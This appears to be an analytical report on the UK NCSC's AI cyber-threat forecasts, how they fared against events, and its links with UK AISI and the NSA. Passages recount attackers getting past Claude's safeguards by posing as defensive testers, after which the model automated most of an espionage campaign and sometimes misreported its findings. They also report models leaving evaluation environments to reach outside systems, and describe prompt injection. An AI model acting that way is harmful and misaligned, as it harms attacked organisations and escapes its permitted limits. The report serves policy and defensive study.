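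Stating an assumption openly is good practice. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should also separate judgements based on information from those that rely only on assumptions, and understand what follows if an assumption is wrong. The NCSC analysts spent one sentence on what would follow if their assumption was wrong and gave no probability for a breakthrough, so a reader cannot work out how likely the forecasts were overall.

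A small chance of a breakthrough could have made a noticeable difference. Suppose that the probability of advanced uses before 2025 was 30% without a breakthrough and 100% with one, and that the probability of a breakthrough was 15%. The overall probability would then be

0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1.00 = 0.405,

or about 40%, which turns "unlikely" into "a realistic possibility". The inputs are invented, but the analysts published nothing that would rule them out.

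The assumption is also a poor guide if progress is steady. Models might improve a little every few months until they could write exploits, without any identifiable breakthrough. The analysts did not name an ability that would have shown the assumption had failed. Repeated tests of new models could have shown this, but UK AISI was only beginning to test models at the time, and the assessment does not mention the institute. Ministers had founded it the previous autumn partly because they were unwilling to assume that AI would bring no great surprises.

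### What readers could do with it

Muncaster (2024), in *The NCSC's Artificial Intelligence Warning*, welcomed the assessment as a way to separate real threats from hype, since security vendors usually drive discussion of the subject. The three experts he interviewed agreed with the NCSC, but all of them worked for companies that sell security or identity-checking products, so their agreement is weak evidence that the threat was as large as the NCSC thought. One of them, Jason Nurse of CybSafe and the University of Kent, considered deepfakes more pressing than malware that adapts to its victim's systems. The assessment does not mention deepfakes.

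Some of the assessment's wording changed as the warning spread. *GCHQ warns that AI will increase the global cyber threat*, a short note by the London law firm Slaughter and May, repeated that AI would "likely" increase the ransomware threat. But it described the increase in the volume and impact of attacks as "expected", where the analysts had called it almost certain. The NCSC had used the same looser word in the headline of its press release.

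A company's head of security might reasonably have found the judgements too general to act on. The analysts did not say which industries faced the greatest risk or how many more attacks to expect, and they made no recommendations. The agency had received a similar complaint in 2022, when a specialist told Tech Monitor that its new principles for securing machine-learning systems were a positive step but "vague" on detail.

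In the press release, the NCSC directed readers to its existing advice on ransomware and basic security. It said that most ransomware incidents result from poor security habits, not sophisticated techniques. If that is right, a small firm should take the same precautions whether or not a criminal used AI to write a phishing email. That advice is less useful to a bank or a power company that has to decide how much extra to spend on security because of AI.

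Some of the judgements were specific enough to act on. The analysts observed that attackers were exploiting flaws sooner and sooner after fixes came out, and thought it highly likely that AI would shorten that time further by finding unpatched machines faster. This gave a manager who allowed staff a month to install updates a reason to shorten the deadline. Pavel Goldman-Kalaydin of the identity-checking company Sumsub suggested to Muncaster that security chiefs should first work out who their main adversaries were. They could then use the NCSC's table to see where the NCSC expected those adversaries to improve.

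### What the NCSC had written before the summit

The policy comment about the Bletchley summit is separate from the analysts' text. Neither their eight key judgements nor the eleven numbered paragraphs of analysis mention the summit, so the forecast would read the same without the comment. The earlier work of the NCSC and its parent, GCHQ, is better evidence of whether the NCSC would have studied AI-enabled hacking anyway.

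By 2020, GCHQ had commissioned the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, to study how British intelligence agencies might use AI. In the resulting paper, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020) wrote a few pages on hostile uses. They described malware that constantly changes its appearance to escape detection, chooses the most vulnerable machines on a network and spreads without instructions from its operator. They also expected attackers to collect people's personal details online and generate fraudulent messages tailored to each victim.

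Much of that passage drew on a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre best known for its work on threats to humanity's survival. Research done for GCHQ therefore included ideas from people concerned with catastrophic risk more than three years before UK AISI existed, and those ideas would still have existed without the government institutes.

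GCHQ's own publications from 2021 and 2022 are weaker evidence that it was studying AI-enabled hacking. *Pioneering a New National Security* (February 2021) said that Britain's adversaries were "actively considering" how to use AI against the country, but it said little more about this and was mostly about ethics and GCHQ's own use of AI. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) was about protecting AI systems from attack. When Cameron said in 2023 that the NCSC had been "focused on" AI for years, she was introducing a speech about securing AI, and the earlier publications are more consistent with work on that subject than with a long study of AI-enabled hacking.

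The best evidence is *ChatGPT and large language models*, published on 14 March 2023, about a month before the government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, UK AISI's predecessor. In it, two of the NCSC's technical directors, David C and Paul J, asked whether the new chatbots helped cyber criminals. They expected more convincing phishing emails, especially from skilled attackers who wrote poorly in their victims' language. An expert, they thought, would still write complex malware faster from scratch than by correcting a chatbot's mistakes, but they warned that this balance would change as models improved. They saw a low risk that a less skilled attacker would produce highly capable malware. Infosecurity Magazine reported the assessment under the headline *NCSC Calms Fears Over ChatGPT Threat*.

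David C and Paul J had already outlined most of the January 2024 assessment, including the emphasis on phishing and the continued need for experts. The two documents differ on what happens after a break-in. David C and Paul J thought that an intruder who got stuck inside a network might ask a chatbot how to gain more privileges or find data, and so carry out attacks that would otherwise be beyond their ability. Ten months later, the analysts judged that AI would give novices no uplift in lateral movement.

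By June 2023 the subject was an official priority. In *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, Cameron (2023) listed three areas of work on AI. The last was to understand how hostile states and criminals were using it and how to disrupt them. Cameron welcomed the summit, which the prime minister had already announced, so the speech was not wholly independent of the politics. But she complained of "huge dystopian hype" about AI, which she feared would distract from practical security, so her interest in the subject does not seem to have come from fear of catastrophe.

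The central conclusion of the NCSC's January 2024 assessment was in print before the summit. In October 2023 the UK government published a paper for the summit, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, in which officials judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, and that it was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025. The NCSC made the first judgement in almost the same words in its *Annual Review 2023*, where it also reported "a significant amount of activity" across government to assess the threats from AI. The October paper lists intelligence assessments among its sources, so some government analysts had evidently already written about these risks, but it does not say which agency they worked for or how much they had written about hacking.

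The NCSC would therefore very likely have assessed AI-enabled hacking without UK AISI. The summit may have affected when the agency published its assessment, and perhaps how much it made public. Any such effect would be due to the summit rather than the institute, since a government can hold a conference without founding a testing body.

None of this earlier writing suggests that the NCSC was about to test models itself. When David C and Paul J mentioned "incredible demonstrations" of chatbots helping to write malware, they linked to a news story and reported no experiment of their own. The October paper acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to measure AI models or compare their performance, and that governments would "highly likely" lack full insight into what the companies were building.

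## The NCSC's assessments of 2025 and 2026, and how the forecasts fared

The NCSC has replaced its January 2024 forecast twice. It published a second assessment on 7 May 2025, covering the period to 2027, and a third in November 2026, covering the period to 2028. Enough has happened to check the first two against events, though the second's forecast period has not ended.

### From phishing to software flaws

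Pat McFadden, a senior cabinet minister, launched the second assessment at CYBERUK, the NCSC's annual conference. According to Tech Monitor, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". The analysts had presumably first written it for officials with security clearance, and nobody outside government knows what they took out before publication. Intelligence agencies routinely write such assessments, so McFadden's remark is further evidence that the NCSC would have studied AI-enabled hacking without UK AISI.

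In 2024 the NCSC's analysts expected AI to help novices most with social engineering. Their later assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged it "highly likely" (80–90%) that the most significant development would come from using AI to find software flaws and develop exploits. It mentioned social engineering once, in a list of things attackers were already doing with AI, and did not use the word "phishing".

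A known flaw has a fix, but many owners have not installed it. The analysts wrote that attackers were exploiting such flaws within days of disclosure, and that AI would almost certainly shorten the delay further. They also thought it highly likely that AI would improve the discovery of zero-days by skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own.

The analysts also adopted the term "frontier AI". They wrote that keeping pace with it would almost certainly be critical to security for the next decade, and their glossary definition closely follows the one the government had used for the Bletchley summit. This suggests that the summit influenced how the NCSC described AI models. The assessment reports no test of a model and does not mention UK AISI, so it does not show that the analysts used the institute's results.

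The analysts dropped "transformative AI" from the glossary and no longer assumed that there would be no breakthrough. Instead, they wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which means a probability of 55–75% if they used "likely" in its formal sense. This was more candid than the old assumption, but they did not explain whether their other probabilities already allowed for a surprise.

Two further changes make the assessments harder to compare. The analysts dropped the table that graded how much AI would help each class of attacker, and they added attacks on AI systems themselves, which they had left out in 2024. One example was prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that its owner did not intend. The analysts also warned that AI developers might put speed of release ahead of security.

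The practical message for most organisations was to install fixes within days, a clearer priority than the 2024 assessment had given them. The analysts saw only a remote chance (up to about 5%) that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027, so they expected a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attackers and a large number that did not. The NCSC made this divide the main point of its press release.

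### Attacks on infrastructure by 2028

The NCSC's third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers current trends in AI-enabled attacks and projections to 2028. In the same month, the agency published its Annual Review 2026. In one chapter, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations.

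In the review's most quoted forecast, the agency thought it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). It thought it equally likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, called China the state "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

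The analysts had already raised concerns about infrastructure in May 2025, when they saw a "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. In June 2026 the agency thought that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. These forecasts are about different things, so the stronger wording does not mean that a single probability doubled in eighteen months. The November forecast is more useful because it is about a ransomware attack, and people can agree more easily on whether one has happened than on whether systems have become "more vulnerable".

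Even so, people may disagree about whether the forecast has come true. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries a model while it runs, or one written with a model's help. Counting the second kind would make the forecast almost certain to come true, since criminals already attack infrastructure with ransomware and can easily use AI to write code. Investigators may also be unable to tell how much of a program a model wrote.

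As in 2024, the NCSC used firmer language with the press than in the forecast. The headline of *Cyber chief*, its press release for the review, described Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without saying how likely they were. Horne also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase is not on the probability yardstick, so readers can't tell how likely he thought the rise was.

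The agency still did not expect AI to transform the methods of attack. *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Burrows, 2026) reported that it thought hostile groups were more likely to use AI to extend existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. A week earlier, governments and companies had been rushing out fixes for two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. But many attackers do not need new flaws. The review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. Phishing was no longer prominent in the forecasts but was still a common way in.

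NCSC officials also differed in emphasis on whether AI would benefit attackers or defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers and that attacks would therefore probably grow. Six weeks later the agency wrote in the review that defenders would keep a "structural advantage" because they control the systems under attack, but that they would have to invest to realise it. The two positions are compatible if Chismon was describing the present and the review a possible future, but a hospital with old equipment and no money to replace it is in the position Chismon described.

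### Checking the forecasts

The table compares the main forecasts that were specific enough to check with events up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Stated likelihood | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | The most serious incidents rose by half in the 2025 figures; the part AI played is unknown | Probably right, but unproven |
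| 2024: attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | No clear public case | Right, as far as outsiders can tell |
| 2024: AI will give highly capable states minimal help with lateral movement | None given | AI did much of this work in a state-sponsored campaign in 2025 | Too low, on the evidence of one campaign |
| 2025: AI will increase attacks on known flaws by 2027 | Almost certain | The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses from September 2026 | Right |
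| 2025: AI tools will give a wider range of attackers the ability to break in | Highly likely | Attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models | Right |
| 2025: AI will improve skilled attackers' discovery of zero-days by 2027 | Highly likely | AI has found serious new flaws, but attackers' own discoveries are mostly secret | Undecided |
| 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear by 2027 | Unlikely | AI did most of the work in one campaign, but people approved the main steps | Not yet wrong |

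The forecast about volume and impact should be the easiest to check, because the NCSC publishes annual figures. In its 2025 review it classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant", according to Parliament's science and technology office, POST. Jarnecki (2025) noted in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* that the number of "highly significant" incidents, a more serious category, had risen by 50% in a year. But in the 2026 review the agency counted 80 nationally significant incidents among the 337 that needed its support. On those figures, serious incidents fell by about 60% in a year when AI models became far better at hacking.

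The two sets of figures are probably not comparable. In April 2026 Horne said that the incident rate had stayed roughly steady since the previous October, according to The Record. At 204 a year, or about four a week, the NCSC would have reached 80 before the end of January, seven months before the review year ended. Either the agency changed what it counts as nationally significant or Horne was speaking imprecisely. Neither set of figures separates AI-assisted attacks from the rest.

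The best evidence for the 2025 forecasts came after the period covered by the 2026 review, which ended on 31 August. In a blog post on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs built for authorised security tests that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack. They exploited no new weaknesses, and ran the programs on cheap open models or on commercial models to which illegal resellers sold them access.

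Three weeks before that post, officials had said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found flaws. Both statements could be true, because attackers can switch to AI without attacking more often overall. The situation may also have changed between the writing of the review and the blog post.

The NCSC's forecasts did well partly because most of them were safe. Five of the six key judgements in the 2025 assessment contain the words "almost certainly", and one of them is that AI would "continue" to make parts of hacking more efficient, which could hardly have been wrong. The riskier judgement about full automation is in the body of the assessment rather than among the key judgements.

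The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how much depends on that one judgement. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 95% that comes true scores

(0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025.

If "unlikely" means 30%, the judgement on automation will score 0.09 if no such attack happens and 0.49 if one does. The penalty for being wrong would be nearly 200 times the penalty for each correct "almost certain" forecast.

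### How automated the attacks were

The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely to 2027, and that skilled attackers would have to "remain in the loop". It did not define "advanced" or "fully automated", or say whether it meant the start or the end of 2027.

Within months, a reported espionage campaign cast doubt on the forecast. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, described an operation the company had detected that September. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

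The attackers chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks. They got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company running defensive tests. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation or decide which data to take.

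By that account, people chose the targets and approved the important steps, so the attacks were not fully automated. Claude also sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, and someone had to catch these mistakes. Anthropic regarded them as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Whether the attacks were "advanced" depends on how strictly the word is defined. The attackers worked for a state and chose valuable targets, but they relied mostly on standard open-source security tools. The forecast holds either way, because even a generous reader would not call the campaign "fully automated".

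The reasoning behind the forecast was less accurate. The analysts had expected attackers to experiment with automating "elements" of an attack, but four months later the group that Anthropic caught had automated most of one. They had also expected the most capable states to benefit most from AI through investment, good training data and expertise, while most other groups would rely on commercial and open models. The group appears to have worked for one of those capable states, but it used a commercial product. The campaign also undermines the 2024 judgement that AI would give such states only minimal help in moving from one machine to another.

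All this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which sells AI for defence and benefits when people think its models are powerful. It published few technical details that outsiders could check. But it also had a reason not to publicise that spies had used its product, and the errors it reported make its account more believable.

The attacks of autumn 2026 seem to have been more automated but less sophisticated. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that attackers' software tried to find and exploit weaknesses in organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold that an agent or a person could then use. A few may have run from start to finish without human help, but the NCSC wrote that the tools gave attackers no new capability. Artex, the framework the agency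 saw most often, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission, which suggests that unsophisticated attacks can still reach important targets.

Models also broke into real systems that summer without any attacker directing them. During security evaluations, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents have little bearing on the NCSC's forecast, which was about what hostile groups would do.

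### Whether model tests would have improved the forecasts

A test result alone cannot disprove a forecast of how attackers will behave, but it can count against the analysts' other claim, that skilled attackers would *need* to stay involved, because that claim is about capability. In 2026, models completed UK AISI's test networks without human help, which showed that an attack on a small network without human defenders no longer needs a skilled person to guide it. Attackers may still want people involved, to avoid detection or to choose what to steal.

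It is doubtful that tests would have changed the judgement in May 2025. Models had only just begun to complete expert-level tasks, and UK AISI's first published estimate of how fast they were improving was six months away. Even that estimate would have pointed the analysts towards the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length doubled every eight months, as the institute then believed, it would grow over the 15 months to the start of 2027 to

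16 × 2^(15/8) ≈ 59 minutes.

The faster doubling time of 4.7 months, which UK AISI adopted in February 2026, gives about two and a half hours. Both figures are far below the 20 hours an expert would need to complete The Last Ones, yet Mythos Preview completed that attack in April 2026. The comparison is rough, because Mythos Preview failed most of its attempts, whereas the 16-minute figure requires success 80% of the time. Still, an analyst who extrapolated from the institute's results would probably have underestimated the pace of progress as well.

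Tests would have done more to correct the analysts' assumptions about who could use AI well. Regular results from commercial models would have given them reason to doubt that the most capable states would need to build their own. The results might also have led the analysts to raise the 2024 grade for lateral movement once models began to make progress on practice networks.

The agency's traditional sources were better on other points. Models could complete The Last Ones by April 2026, but the NCSC said the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September. The attackers relied largely on cheap models, resold access and other people's testing software, which the agency learned from organisations that reported incidents. Testing models would not have shown which software criminals would choose or when they would start using it.

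It is unclear how much the analysts used test results in the November 2026 assessment, because the NCSC describes its sources in the same broad terms as before, and several of those terms could cover UK AISI's results. The forecasts that received the most publicity that month were about what attackers would do, and none depended on a test score.

Much clearer evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI announced that two models had solved the Zero Energy test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC responded the same day, calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and telling organisations to reassess their risk. The agency advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. It had published its Annual Review only four weeks earlier, and it changed its advice because of the test, without waiting for an attacker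 to do the same.

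## What the NCSC tests itself and what it takes from the UK institute

The NCSC had contributed to the test that prompted its warning of 1 December. Its specialists had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and AISI says it built a series of harder ranges "in consultation with" the agency. The links between British signals intelligence and the institute date back to the months before the Bletchley summit.

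### GCHQ's director on the advisory board

Two months before the summit, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) announced an advisory board for the Taskforce with members from AI research and national security. The AI Safety Institute's biographies of the members include three senior security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. In 2024 the institute still listed Keast-Butler and Collins as board members, along with Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risk from AI.

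The head of GCHQ sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and so evidently knew what it was planning and had a chance to influence it. People worried about catastrophe therefore cannot take all the credit for the cyber testing that followed, though a board seat is little evidence of involvement in daily work.

The UK institute's researchers came from outside the NCSC. By 2024 it had more than 30 of them, and its research leaders, such as Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, had built their reputations at AI companies and universities. Some GCHQ staff may have worked there on loan, but outsiders would find this hard to check, since even the NCSC's bloggers often sign with a first name and an initial.

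AISI says its partnerships with the NCSC, the defence laboratory Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (a government-backed research programme) and the "national security community" give it insight into existing threats. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists coordination with the NCSC among the main ways of managing the risks of more capable AI, alongside the institute's own testing. Apparently, the security agencies tell the institute what attackers are doing and learn from it what models can do. The terms of that exchange are mostly not public.

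Some of the cooperation is public. In spring 2026, soon after publishing research on how well AI agents could attack networks, UK AISI wrote a blog post with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI, including to harden their systems and detect threats. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces the post.

### Searching government code for flaws

The NCSC's most visible hands-on work with AI models has also been defensive. It runs the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) jointly with the science ministry, UK AISI's parent department. According to the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published on 12 June 2026, GC3 held weekly hackathons where teams used leading AI models to look for flaws in government software. The month-long trial covered nine government organisations, and specialists from the NCSC and UK AISI worked with the teams.

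The teams scanned only code that the government had already made public. Departments check such code before publishing it, so they could send it to an AI company with little further review. This made the trial quick to start, but it left out code that departments consider too sensitive to publish.

GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team set up six AI agents in sequence, each checking and challenging the work of the one before, and a person then verified the results. Another ran ordinary scanning programs, gave the results to a model as leads, had the model read the source code, and used further agents to work out whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude.

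The teams reported 407 findings. The critical ones would have let an attacker bypass a login, read private data or run code on a government machine. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. This understates the cost of each useful finding, because it leaves out staff time and counts flaws that departments already knew about or had guarded against in other ways. The government did not say how many findings were new, or how many the ordinary scanners would have produced alone, so it is hard to tell how much the AI added.

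One flaw was in the code behind an important digital service. The developers had set GitHub, a website for sharing code, to run certain jobs automatically. GitHub normally holds back automatic jobs when a stranger proposes a change to the code, but here a stranger could start one by posting a specially worded comment on somebody else's proposal. The job copied text from the comment into its settings and later ran that text as a command. A stranger could therefore have used a public comment to run commands, perhaps to steal passwords and then approve changes to the service's code.

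GC3 concluded that the design of the process mattered more than the choice of model. Citing UK AISI's research and its own experience, it reported that many leading and near-leading models scan code about equally well if people divide up the work sensibly. In the Zero Energy results, however, only the two newest models succeeded. This is probably because scanning code breaks down into small jobs that a person can check, whereas a network attack is a long chain of steps that the model has to complete without help. Rankings of models therefore matter much more to an agency warning the country about attackers than to a department repairing its own software.

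The trial aimed to find and fix flaws, not to measure how far a model could get alone. It also did not rank the models or compare them with earlier ones, so it could not replace the institute's evaluations. GC3 started from UK AISI's results and argued that tests in artificial settings are only a limited guide to real use. It filled this gap in the institute's work by using real software, which the institute's practice networks lack. A second phase will include more departments and models and extend the search to closed code.

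Other NCSC projects are also defensive. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the agency's director of operations, said in June that models were finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. The NCSC and the science ministry also plan a national system called Cyber Shield to find flaws in old systems and coordinate repairs. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reports that the NCSC had not yet detected any attack by a fully autonomous AI system when it announced the plan. It was responding to models' growing capabilities, which UK AISI measures.

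In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, which sets out problems it wants outside researchers to work on. Paul J, presumably the technical director who had assessed ChatGPT in March 2023, and a colleague, Brad A, wrote in the introduction that the latest models were changing what both attackers and defenders could do. The chapter suggests that the NCSC does not expect UK AISI to answer all its questions about AI. It is weak evidence of what the agency cannot do itself, because its own staff could be studying the same questions in secret.

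### Two warnings, a week apart

In late 2026 the NCSC published two warnings about AI-enabled attacks within a week, based on different kinds of evidence. The first, on 24 November, described attackers who used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster, and drew on incidents that organisations had reported. Martin names its authors as David Chismon, an incident handler and the agency's lead data scientist. Four days later *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the weekly newsletter of the NCSC's chief technology officer, drew the lesson that every organisation should get control of the systems it exposes to the internet and be ready to detect and respond to such attacks (Whitehouse, 2026).

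Peter Haigh wrote the second warning, which the NCSC published on 1 December in response to the Zero Energy result. According to KBY Technologies, the agency set three priorities:

- remove internet access from anything that does not need it, and patch and monitor whatever remains
- replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside
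- strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys or multi-factor login, tested backups and rehearsals for an incident

The NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new. A company that had followed Whitehouse's advice would already have started on the first priority. Without the test, the agency would probably have recommended much the same measures, but with less urgency and to a narrower audience. The November incidents mainly concerned organisations that had neglected the basics. Zero Energy was better defended, so the test result gave better-run organisations a reason to worry too. The NCSC told them that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, which would have been much harder to justify from the incidents alone.

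The NCSC also based its timetable on the institute's reporting, which suggested that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months. The NCSC concluded that similar hacking ability would probably reach open models during 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so a lag of four to six months would put that date between mid-March and mid-May 2027. CAISI's broader estimate of eight months would put it in mid-July. The NCSC's forecast was therefore cautious if the lag stays about the same.

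The NCSC needed its own knowledge for other parts of the argument. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks. It was most concerned about organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which the NCSC developed mainly for essential services. UK AISI had tested models against one imaginary company, which could not show how many real companies are weaker. The NCSC also expected that defenders could detect such attacks, a judgement that must have come from elsewhere because Zero Energy had no defenders.

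The agency did not overstate the result. It warned that the test was not proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

An earlier warning had also relied on the institute. In April, after UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was substantially better at hacking than any model it had tested before, the government sent an open letter to business leaders, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar appeal in a separate letter to the *Financial Times*. Martin reported that Chismon argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but Chismon based this on reasoning about how the two sides work. The NCSC can evidently argue about AI without a new test, but the institute's results have given it and ministers a specific event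 to respond to.

### What GCHQ could have done in secret

On the public record, the NCSC depends on UK AISI for evidence of what the newest models can do. The NCSC reported no tests of models in its 2024 and 2025 assessments, its June trial was about repairing software, and it took the main finding of its December warning from UK AISI. Without the institute, Haigh could still have cited OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" and any measurements by universities and security firms. But OpenAI sells the models, so its rating would have been a poor basis for telling British companies to replace their old systems.

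That dependence may be a result of the institute's existence. GCHQ had little reason to build a second testing team to produce public evidence when another department already had one, with GCHQ's director among its advisers. Without the institute, GCHQ might have built one itself.

GCHQ had much of the skill needed to test AI models. NCSC staff could judge whether a practice network was well defended, and the National Cyber Force, GCHQ's partnership with the Ministry of Defence, carries out operations against other people's systems. The force therefore has an obvious interest in whether a model can do a hacker's work. It could also test models on copies of the systems it attacks, and would learn more from that than from tests on an invented company's network.

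On this view, GCHQ could have secretly done the work that the institute did in public. The argument is strongest for models already on the market, since anyone can download an open-weight model and GCHQ could buy access to most commercial ones. It is weaker for tests before release with the safeguards switched off, because those need the developer's cooperation. The companies that promised early access to a civilian safety body might have hesitated to give an unreleased model to an agency that hacks, particularly if their foreign customers were likely to hear about it. GCHQ would also have had to compete with those companies for machine-learning researchers, and it could not have let new recruits publish most of their work.

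Secret tests would have helped the public less even if they had been just as good. The NCSC could have issued the same advice and cited classified evidence, much as the government declassified an intelligence assessment in May 2025, but readers would have had to take the finding on trust. UK AISI published its costs, which allowed KBY Technologies to argue that cost was unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. The institute also disclosed the misconfiguration in its range, so critics could discount the result accordingly. An intelligence agency can publish such details, but it has more reasons not to, especially if it uses the same models in its own operations.

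Any testing by GCHQ itself is classified, so outsiders do not know whether it began before the Taskforce did, whether it covers unreleased models, or how its results compare with the institute's. They also do not know what UK AISI shares with GCHQ privately. The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra more than two weeks before it published the results, and the NCSC responded the day they came out, so the NCSC almost certainly saw them in advance. It may already have known them on 24 November, when it was telling the public about much less capable attackers.

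## The NSA AI Security Center, 2023 to 2025

Outsiders can only guess whether GCHQ has tested AI models in secret, but the American government said publicly that it wanted secret tests. In October 2024 the White House told the NSA to have its AI Security Center develop classified tests of how much AI models could help hackers. The center was then nearly 13 months old, and its published work had instead been about how to stop foreign spies and saboteurs from stealing AI systems or tampering with them.

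### Five weeks before Bletchley

General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. Britain already had its Frontier AI Taskforce, but neither Britain nor the United States had yet announced an AI safety institute. The center followed an NSA study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*.

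Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, reported that the center would bring together AI security activities that the NSA already had under way. Nakasone cited espionage and competition with China as reasons for the center. He warned that adversaries who had stolen American intellectual property for decades would try to take over the country's advances in AI and corrupt its use of them. Neither account of the speech mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

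The NSA put the AI Security Center inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies and foreign partners to protect defence contractors from hackers. The new unit therefore had industry contacts from the start, and it was part of the NSA's defensive work rather than its offensive hacking.

### What the NSA meant by AI security

Nakasone described the center as the NSA's "focal point" for using foreign intelligence to protect AI. MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center* reported that the center would help develop best practices, principles, "evaluation methodology" and risk frameworks for AI security. It would also promote the secure use of AI among defence contractors and in national security systems, the government networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work. The center would also help companies understand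 who was trying to steal their intellectual property.

An intelligence agency can give companies warnings that a civilian institute lacks the sources to provide. A company can look for intruders on its own network, but the NSA may learn from an intercepted message that a foreign service is planning to break in.

The scope of "evaluation methodology" depends on what the NSA meant by AI security, though the phrase could describe the institutes' work. Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A system learns the wrong thing if someone slips false examples into its training data, does the wrong thing if someone tricks it with a misleading input, and reveals the wrong thing if someone gets it to disclose a secret. The center's current web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, still uses this definition under the unit's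 new name. It adds that AI security protects training data, models and their abilities from digital attack, theft and damage.

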